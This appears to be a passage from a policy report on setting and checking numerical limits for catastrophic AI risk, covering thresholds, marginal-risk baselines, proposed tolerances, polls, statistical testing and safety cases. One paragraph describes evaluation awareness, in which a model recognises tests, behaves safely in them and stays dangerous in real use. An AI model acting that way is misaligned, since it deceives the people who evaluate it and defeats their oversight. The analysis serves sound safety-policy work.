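Critics answer that a threshold still implies a tolerance but hides it. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still defines acceptable risk through its choice of safeguards, but in a way that outsiders cannot easily examine. Suppose two companies publish the same threshold, requiring "strong safeguards" once a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and that without safeguards the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 in 1,000 a year. One company accepts safeguards that stop 90% of attacks, while the other requires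 safeguards that stop 99%. If the risk falls in proportion, the first has accepted a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 and the second 1 in 100,000.

This argument is right that the companies have made a choice, but that doesn't mean either of them knows the number. If the starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is a guess, so are the other two. Publishing a tolerance would not make the figure more accurate, but it would force the company to write down its guess, and anyone could then see whether a later framework accepted more risk. New Zealand's figure for banking crises was useful in this way, although nobody could verify it.

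American nuclear regulators can connect their surrogate measure, core damage frequency, to a limit on deaths. AI developers have published no such calculation for their thresholds, so readers cannot tell from a threshold's text whether it is ten times too strict or a thousand times too loose.

Ziosi and colleagues describe the problem in terms of ordinary risk management, in which an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable during planning, before any analysis, and later compares its estimates with that standard. A company that chooses thresholds without a tolerance has skipped the first step. They include the decision to accept a risk among the stages that still have unresolved problems, and warn that new practices for frontier AI are often out of line with established risk management and may undermine it, but they propose no solutions.

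It separates three kinds of problem: those that await scientific agreement, those where AI practice conflicts with established methods, and those where people fail to apply what they know. The distinction is useful here because the missing tolerance is not purely a scientific problem. Better science might narrow the estimates of a pandemic's probability, but it would not settle what probability is acceptable. A company could consult the public or a government about that now.

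### How marginal risk lets total risk rise

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds compared with a chosen baseline. If a model's advice on explosives is no better than a library book's, the model adds little risk, even though explosives are dangerous. The idea is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on the baseline, and several developers use one that includes their competitors' models.

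Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another company had already released an equally dangerous model without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause, and Google DeepMind first included one in version 3.0. Meta built the comparison into its thresholds, which applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

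Small increases in risk can accumulate under such rules. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, and every developer will release a model if it raises that chance by no more than 10% over the current level. If the first release adds the full 10%, the risk becomes 1.1 in 10,000. The second developer measures from that new level, so its release can raise the risk to 1.21 in 10,000. After ten such releases the risk is about 2.6 in 10,000, and after 25 it is nearly 11 in 10,000, more than ten times the original level, even though every developer stayed within its limit.

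The problem is worse when models are substitutes, because attackers will use whichever is easier. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 if at least one of two equally capable models lacks strong safeguards, and 1 in 10,000 if both have them. If neither has them, neither company can reduce the risk by protecting only its own model. Each can truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero, even though together they are responsible for nine-tenths of the danger. Meta's wording would cover neither model, because neither "uniquely" enables the attack.

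Developers reply that acting alone would harm their business and achieve nothing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has observed that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. That is true for a single company, and its customers would also lose a useful product without anyone becoming safer. However, the argument depends on a company's decision having no effect on its competitors. When each framework refers to what others do, one company's lower standard becomes part of everyone else's baseline, and Stelling and colleagues cite researchers who fear that standards will fall together.

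A different baseline would reduce the problem. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that information was already available. The EU Code is less cautious in one place, where it exempts a model from its security requirements if anyone can already download a more capable one. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but the exemption covers more models each time a developer openly releases a stronger one.

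A company has little control over its competitors' behaviour, but an agency with power over all of them could cut the risk in the example tenfold by requiring both companies to add safeguards. The relevant measure for such an agency is the total risk from all the models it oversees, compared with a baseline that does not change when a developer releases another model.

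## Proposed numerical limits for catastrophic AI harm

Few researchers have named a yearly probability of AI catastrophe that they would accept. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed the best-known figure, at most a 1 in 100 million chance of human extinction each year. Extending British safety limits to human extinction gives limits from 1 in 10,000 to less than 1 in 100 quintillion, and one economic model can justify a one-off risk of 2% or of more than 90%. These figures differ mostly because they reflect different views of what a limit should protect, so better data about AI would not close the gaps.

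### Russell's comparison with nuclear power

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, bases his limit on nuclear safety. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he argued that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Shortform's summary of a podcast from December 2025 gives the limit as 1 in 100 million.

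Those multiples imply a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly equal to a 10% risk spread over a century. The same interview cites estimates of the risk of catastrophic harm, with no time period, from the heads of AI companies: 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. If the 10% applied to the next decade, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 100, and the multiples of Russell's limit would be ten times as large.

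Russell starts from 1 in 10 million, which is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. His figure matches a British one, the frequency at which ONR stops pressing for improvements against accidents that kill 100 or more people. If he had started from the NRC benchmark and tightened it by the same factor of 10 to 100, his limit would have been 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million.

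That factor has no derivation either. Extinction would kill 80 million times as many people as an accident with 100 deaths, so a limit that tightened in proportion to deaths would be far stricter than Russell's. His argument works better as a minimum demand that society require more safety of a machine that could kill everyone than it does of a reactor. NDTV also quoted him urging governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", which is what a line on an FN graph does.

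### Calls for a limit without a figure

Much of the research debate goes back to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). The paper distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit how likely a harm of a given severity may be. It advises companies to choose a risk threshold first and then model how each dangerous capability might lead to harm. A company would set its capability threshold where the estimated risk became too high, and would rely mainly on that threshold from day to day.

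Koessler and colleagues proposed no figure of their own, but they examined how other regulators had chosen theirs. Some had started from risks that people already take, such as driving, and a few had weighed costs against benefits. Most had copied another industry or country. Copying works tolerably well for individual risk, where many regulators use 1 in a million a year. It fails for large accidents because existing limits vary so widely that an AI agency could find a precedent for almost any number within their range. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from 1 in a million a year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion a year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

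They suspected that AI would need its own weighing of costs and benefits, since no other industry offers comparable benefits. Shipping regulators had tried something similar by calculating aviation's benefit to society per death, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because a company earns little from many of the scientific advances its models make possible.

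Later work has mostly repeated the call for a numerical limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers eventually express their tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. Until then, they could describe the harm as a scenario and attach a numerical probability to it. An agency could adopt this compromise now, since it doesn't require a single unit for deaths, money and political damage. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts, who generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds together. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction had decided on acceptable failure rates even for ordinary high-risk uses of AI. The paper calls for public deliberation like the process that produced aviation's standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

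### Extending the British figures to everyone alive

HSE wrote its limits for factories, so an extrapolation to human extinction is not British policy. The extrapolation is still useful because it shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure.

If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals the chance that it happens, so HSE's limit for a member of the public would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year. That equals an average of 800,000 deaths a year and about a 1% chance of extinction each century.

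If a line with a slope of minus one runs through HSE's limit for large accidents (1 in 5,000 a year for 50 or more deaths), the constant is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01, and the limit for 8 billion deaths is:

0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 in a trillion a year

That is once in 800 billion years. With a slope of minus two, the constant is 50² × 1/5,000, or 0.5, and the limit becomes:

0.5 ÷ (8,000,000,000)² ≈ 8 in a sextillion a year (8 × 10⁻²¹)

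| Basis of the limit | Yearly chance of extinction allowed | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for an individual | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| ONR's limit for 100 or more deaths, not scaled up | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level for an individual | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 80 to 8 |
| HSE's limit for 50 deaths, slope minus one | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |
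| HSE's limit for 50 deaths, slope minus two | About 1 in 128 quintillion | 0.00000000006 |

HSE's individual and societal limits agree for a site where a single accident would kill all 100 neighbours. Both then allow such an accident with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, or 0.01 deaths a year on average. If more people move in, the individual limit stays the same because no single person's risk has changed. The societal limit with a slope of minus one holds the average at 0.01 deaths a year however many people live nearby, so the permitted frequency falls as the population grows. At 8 billion people, it is 80 million times stricter than the individual limit. A slope of minus two makes little difference between 50 and 100 deaths, but at 8 billion it makes the societal limit another 160 million times stricter.

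*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) recounts that the engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, had already observed that individual and societal risk reflect values that often conflict. Neither measure is wrong, but the societal line allows 0.01 deaths a year for one industrial site, an assumption that does not transfer to AI. A technology that billions of people use might warrant a larger allowance. If the allowance grew in proportion to the number of people at risk, the result would return to 1 in 10,000.

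The extrapolation therefore gives a usable upper bound but no usable lower bound. An agency that followed British practice could hardly choose a limit for extinction looser than 1 in 10,000 a year. The strictest figures have no practical meaning. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth roughly once in 100 million years, and even the slope of minus one would require extinction from AI to be thousands of times less likely than such an impact.

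### Weighing growth against extinction

Economists approach the question from the other side and ask how much risk AI's benefits would be worth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, imagined an AI that raises the growth of consumption to 10% a year but carries a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he showed that society should keep using it as long as:

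yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

Economists value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly 6 times the $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, another year of AI therefore brings an expected loss equivalent to 6% of consumption and a gain of 10%. At 2% a year, the loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so society should never switch the AI on.

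As people become richer, an extra year of life becomes more valuable to them compared with extra goods, so the cost rises until it cancels the gain. How soon this happens depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value, which economists represent with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without end. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can break through. For a chance of extinction of 1% a year, Jones calculated:

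| γ | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones acknowledges that he made up the 1% and 2% figures as illustrations. With γ at 1, raising the figure from 1% to 2% changes the best decision from accepting a one-in-three risk of human extinction to accepting no risk.

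His second model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts the AI. It also allows AI to halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years, the model's figure without AI, to 200. The table gives the highest such risk worth taking.

| What AI brings if humanity survives | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
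| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

The 7.1% figure for infinite consumption reflects diminishing returns. With γ at 2, if death counts as 0 and an average American life today as 6, the ceiling on wellbeing is 7, so infinite wealth adds only one unit. A person choosing between a certain 6 and a gamble on 7 should accept up to a one-in-seven chance of death, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of that extra unit anyway, after discounting, which halves the acceptable risk to 7%.

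The benefit of longer life has no such ceiling. The years it adds can be weighed directly against the years lost to extinction, so halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, while infinite wealth barely changes it.

These percentages are break-even points, at which the danger cancels the entire benefit of AI, so an agency should not read them as tolerances. Jones also considered only two options, adopting AI now or never, though he acknowledged that it might be better to wait while researchers reduce the risk. "The AI Dilemma", a post that extends his model for readers in the effective altruism movement, adds the option of a pause. According to an announcement in August 2025, a coding error had affected the post's results, and corrected code found pauses worthwhile in some cases. Results this sensitive to a coding error are a weak basis for a legal limit.

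Other assumptions lead to much more caution. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a risk of extinction that grows over time but never exceeds one in a million. A planner acting for society would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, especially if the planner cared a lot about the future and AI made the economy grow fast. The economic literature therefore does not supply a numerical limit. Its most useful lesson is that someone who defends a high tolerance for extinction must either reject diminishing returns or believe that AI will greatly extend life.

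### What the public would accept

The most direct evidence of public tolerance is a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, described in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). Of the respondents, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

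These answers are hard to reconcile. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million. A 1% risk is 300,000 times higher, yet only half the sample ruled it out, even though almost everyone wanted aviation's standard. People may have taken "aviation safety" to mean strict rules in general, or found small probabilities hard to judge. Support for moving from 5% to 0.5% shows that people prefer the lower figure, but not that they would accept it.

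Noetel, a researcher on the survey, used the results to argue for regulation. The article does not give the exact questions or the period over which the 5% and 0.5% apply. Its headline comparison is also unclear, because it places the multiple of 4,000 beside a risk per flight without explaining the conversion. Applied to aviation's 150 deaths a year, the multiple would give 600,000 deaths, which roughly matches the article's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day.

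American polls measure related attitudes. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, reports on a September 2026 poll of Americans by Public First for Politico. In that poll, 43% would let the United States fall behind other countries to make AI safer, 37% would take risks to stay ahead, and 78% saw at least some risk that AI would destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. A CBS News poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

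How much people worry about a risk is a poor guide to how much of it they would tolerate. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) polled 3,008 registered voters and found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The voters who predicted extinction probably answered without much thought, because taking both answers literally would mean that millions of people regard their probable death as a minor matter. To learn how much risk people would tolerate, an agency would have to bring them together for several days, as citizens' juries do, and show them what a probability means in deaths and in lost benefits.

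### Objections to setting a number

Jones treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each person's risk is the same. He recognises that many people find the second much worse. Their reason is that extinction leaves nobody to rebuild, which an FN line cannot capture even with a steep slope. With a slope of minus two, the frequency limit for an event that kills 99% of humanity is only 2% higher than the limit for one that kills everyone. An agency that also considers extinction much worse would have to write a separate, stricter limit for it.

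Jones found that concern for future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. When he lowered the discount rate in the model with infinite consumption and γ at 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because a longer future was at stake. When AI also halved the death rate, the same change raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. In a simpler case with a fixed number of births, a planner who gave future lives full weight would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to double everyone's lifespan. The result depends on humanity never finding those medical advances another way. If a safer route could deliver them a few decades later, the planner would have little reason to take the risk.

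A limit also does not provide consent. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Russell's accusation that technology executives are playing "Russian roulette", and the people at risk did not agree to that risk. HSE's reply to this objection, that society consents through its parliament, is much weaker here because a British agency answers to less than 1% of the people human extinction would kill, and even an American one answers to about 4%. The best available reply is that refusing to set a limit does not obtain consent either, since governments that allow development already permit some level of risk. An international agreement on the figure would go further towards meeting the objection.

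Other critics say the risk is too uncertain to compare with any limit. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment above 10%. Part of the experts' disagreement may reflect unequal knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned, although people who already fear AI are presumably more likely to study its safety.

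Uncertainty matters less when every serious estimate falls on the same side of the limit. In a study reported by UQ News (2026), experts judged 5 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm, even if society adopted practical safeguards over five years. Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said such risks would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. The study counted social harms such as authoritarian takeover as well as deaths, so its figures can't be compared directly with a limit on mortality. Even so, the estimates would have to be too high by a factor of a million or more for the risks to meet Russell's limit. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will reject the estimates, but a published limit at least makes clear how large an error they must show.

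The objection that delay would lead to deaths is harder to answer. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about 0.4 points. (The true threshold is lower, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old and extinction would also kill the young.) Once the total risk is well below that level, further delay would lead to more deaths among people now alive than it could prevent. Under these assumptions, an agency could not defend a limit of 1 in 100 million by counting present lives. It would have to appeal to future generations or to the wrong of imposing the risk, or argue that the promised cures are speculative. The last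 argument is strong, since nobody has shown that AI will halve the death rate, let alone immediately.

Small yearly risks also accumulate. The same Sputnik report mentioned two Anthropic employees who put the chance that AI will destroy humanity within ten years at 10%, or about 1% a year, a rate at which the chance would reach 33% after 40 years. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) separated estimates for ten years, 50 years and single events because some dangers recur every year while others arise once, when someone first builds a particular kind of system. An annual limit suits the recurring dangers. For the others, an agency could set a lifetime limit and divide it across decades. If it allowed a risk of 1 in 2,000 in the first decade and half the previous decade's amount in each later one, the total would never exceed 1 in 1,000.

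### Dividing a limit among developers

A limit on the total risk tells no single company what it may do, so the agency has to share it out. Suppose a government allows all AI systems together a 1 in a million chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and five large developers operate under the agency's authority:

| Stage | Yearly limit |
|---|---|
| All AI systems | 1 in 1 million |
| The agency's five developers, after setting half aside for foreign and unregulated models | 1 in 2 million |
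| Each developer | 1 in 10 million |
| Each model, if a developer has 20 in circulation | 1 in 200 million |

Old models count as well as new ones, because people can still misuse them. A developer that never withdraws a model would therefore face a tighter limit on each release.

The agency could also divide the limit by type of danger. American space regulators once allowed a rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same, as Koessler and colleagues note. A combined limit lets a developer whose model is weak at biology but good at hacking use more of its allowance for hacking risks. Separate limits are easier to assign to specialists and stop one poorly understood danger from taking up the whole allowance.

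Equal shares are simple, but when a sixth company enters the market, the other five must become safer or give up some of their models. The agency could hold back a reserve for newcomers, or allocate shares according to how many people use each company's products, although that would favour the largest firms. It could also let companies trade their shares, as power companies trade permits to pollute. Trading would direct the allowance to the most valuable uses without raising the total, but companies would be selling the right to endanger people who receive none of the money.

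If each developer stays within its share, the chance that at least one developer's model causes a catastrophe cannot exceed the sum of the shares, even if a flaw common to all the models makes them fail together. This holds only if each company counts every catastrophe that might happen through its own model. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking whether the harm would have occurred "but for the model", but that test has the same flaw as marginal risk when two models are substitutes, so the agency would have to count the danger against both companies' shares. It would also need to reserve part of the limit for disasters that several models cause by interacting, since no developer's own estimate would include them.

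## Checking an AI system against a numerical limit

Testing can show that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, or perhaps once in 10,000, but many of the limits researchers have discussed for catastrophic AI harm are far lower. To check a system against those limits, an agency would have to rely on structured arguments, risk models and expert forecasts, and nobody has validated any of these for catastrophes. Auditors could check much of the work behind an estimate, but they could not confirm that the estimate is correct.

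### How many clean trials a limit requires

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials of a system and see no failures. If the true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test, called the 95% upper bound, is given by:

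(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

One failure in 3 million trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 630,000, and testers would then need about 1.7 million more trials without a failure to bring it back down to 1 in a million.

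These rates are per attempt, so an agency with a yearly limit must also estimate how many attempts people will make in a year. If 10,000 malicious users each make 100 attempts a year, a safeguard that fails once in a million attempts will fail about once a year.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

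They calculated what testers with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* is:

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To have even odds that it will last another billion hours, testers would have to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to about 114 years. Testers who already trusted the system could reach the same conclusion sooner, but mainly because of that trust. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a system will typically last a million hours, they would have to believe it before the test began.

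Littlewood and Strigini then looked for other evidence that could justify so much trust. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures after each fix.

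A company's good record helps only a little. If its methods have produced a sufficiently reliable product ten times out of ten, and testers know nothing else about those methods, they should still allow a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fall short. Backup versions written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, which limits how much they help. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Combining all this evidence increases confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

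Some complex systems prove extremely reliable. American telephone exchanges reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned this from years of use, and an agency cannot wait for the same kind of evidence about catastrophes. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the later international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but says that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

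Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion was to design the wider system so that it does not need such reliable software. British nuclear inspectors did this when they required new reactors to have a simpler backup to their safety software. A comparable backup for AI might be a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, so that preventing an epidemic does not depend on a model refusing every dangerous request.

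### Why AI trials are a poor sample

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use. Tests of AI systems usually meet neither assumption.

Suppose testers write 3,000 dangerous requests and use software to reword each one 1,000 times. This gives them 3 million trials, but only about 3,000 are independent if all the versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together. The upper bound is then 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in a million.

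Representative testing is harder still, because attackers search for a request that works and then share it, rather than choosing requests at random. A safeguard that stops all but one in a million random attempts may fail almost every time against people who have copied the one that succeeded. Developers also retrain their models and connect them to new tools, so earlier test results describe a different system from the one in use.

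A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in real use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a workshop raised this concern, known as evaluation awareness, but gives no figures for how common it is. For example, if a model recognises 99% of 3 million tests and always behaves safely when it does, only 30,000 tests show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. If it passes all of those, the bound on its failure rate in such situations is 1 in 10,000. A model that recognised every test could have a perfect record and still be dangerous, and testers may not know what share it recognised.

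### From claim to evidence

Since testing is not enough, a developer can put its results into a safety case, as nuclear operators already do. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a published template for an "inability" argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. The template concerns cyberattacks and has three levels:

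1. **Claim.** Deploying the system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk.
2. **Argument.** The system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.
3. **Evidence.** Test results and other records support each part of the argument.

The template handles new kinds of attack differently, because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of. It relies on the company to detect any such attack and take the system offline within seven days. That depends on three smaller claims: the company will detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five and switch the system off within one. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of a drill, and an argument that the evidence is good enough.

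Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a step might be wrong. They might find, for example, that the designers of a test had assumed that AI lacked the ability in question. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. Outsiders can be better at finding defeaters than the developer's own staff. When outside reviewers examined the safety case for a missile defence system, they found that the system might launch a missile inadvertently. One person involved said the reviewers found this partly because they had not assumed that the system was safe.

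Under the seven-day plan, if the company doubts that it would notice a new kind of attack within a day, it has to assess the risk from attacks it cannot describe. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest putting more emphasis on resilience. Seven days may also be too long, because a self-spreading attack could do most of its damage within hours.

### How doubts add up

A safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, and an agency will want to know how confident it can be in that claim. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate this for the seven-day plan using the Assurance 2.0 method. The plan has seven parts that must all hold: three pieces of evidence, a justification for each, and a justification for thinking that the three smaller claims the evidence supports are enough.

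Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine the seven probabilities. One is to multiply them, which is correct if the parts are independent. The other is to add up the seven doubts (100% minus each probability) and subtract the total from 100%, which gives a minimum for the combined probability whether or not the parts are independent.

| Confidence in each of the seven parts | Overall, by multiplying | Overall, by adding doubts |
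|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative confidence figures of 60%, 90% and 80% to the three pieces of evidence and allowed for some doubt about the justifications. Overall confidence came to 20% when they multiplied the figures and zero when they added up the doubts. Reaching 95% overall would take about 99.3% confidence in every part, and the plan is only a small fragment of a full safety case.

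These methods also penalise thorough work. Each extra step that carries any doubt lowers the total, so a company could improve its score by leaving a step out. A second, independent argument for the same claim should raise confidence, but neither formula accounts for that without adjustment. The developers of Assurance 2.0 advise using the probabilities mainly for less critical systems, not those an AI agency would worry about most. Barrett and colleagues nevertheless found the exercise useful for improving a safety case. It can show a developer which doubts to investigate first.

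Confidence in a claim is different from the risk that the claim describes, and an agency with a numerical limit has to combine the two. Suppose a safety case concludes that a model's yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in a million, and the agency is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the agency thinks the risk could be 1 in 1,000. The average risk is then:

0.95 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 20,000

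That is fifty times the figure in the safety case, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Tightening the claim to 1 in a billion would barely change the result. The agency would need more than 99.9% confidence in the argument to bring the average down to 1 in a million, and Barrett and colleagues' results suggest that such confidence is unattainable.

### Breaking a cyberattack into steps

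Quantitative risk models try to estimate the harm itself. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors. With invented figures, 100 criminal groups that each attempt 10 attacks a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success would cause:

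100 × 10 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million a year

If AI raised these factors to 150 groups, 20 attempts per group, an 8% success rate and $250,000 in damage per success, total damage would rise sixfold to $60 million, even though no factor had more than doubled.

The chance that an attack succeeds is estimated by multiplying the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network, gaining more control over it and avoiding detection. If an attack needs five steps and each has a 50% chance of working, it succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70%, the attack succeeds about 17% of the time.

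To estimate AI's effect on each factor, Murray and colleagues used two sets of test tasks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws), as key risk indicators. They asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. In October 2025, when they ran the models, the best scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. They also considered a future AI that could solve every task. Once models solve all the tasks, the scores cannot show any further increase in risk, so such indicators are useful only for a short time.

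Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached for the study took part, and they assessed only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. For each factor and level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. A computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range and calculated the damage. Repeating this many times produced a distribution of possible yearly losses.

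The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's gave suitably wide ranges, but others did not. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its level without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that level. Another gave the same estimate for a factor no matter how capable the AI was.

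For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. They could compare it with the human experts only on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large. An agency could therefore move a system across a limit by changing who made the estimates.

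In the models, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the damage appeared to fall, partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the worst outcomes from the average. The researchers explained this effect, which readers could otherwise mistake for evidence that AI reduces damage.

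Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their models' exact numbers. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and the models don't account for defenders adapting or for entirely new kinds of attack. The models also estimate average yearly losses, whereas a limit on catastrophe concerns the chance that losses exceed some very high level. For now, the models are mainly useful for helping experts identify which factor they disagree about.

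An agency may be better off using broad probability bands than exact probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that uses bands spanning orders of magnitude. With these bands, an agency could not distinguish a risk of 1 in a million from 1 in 2 million, but it could tell if a system was a thousand times over its limit.

### Risk models and intolerable-risk thresholds

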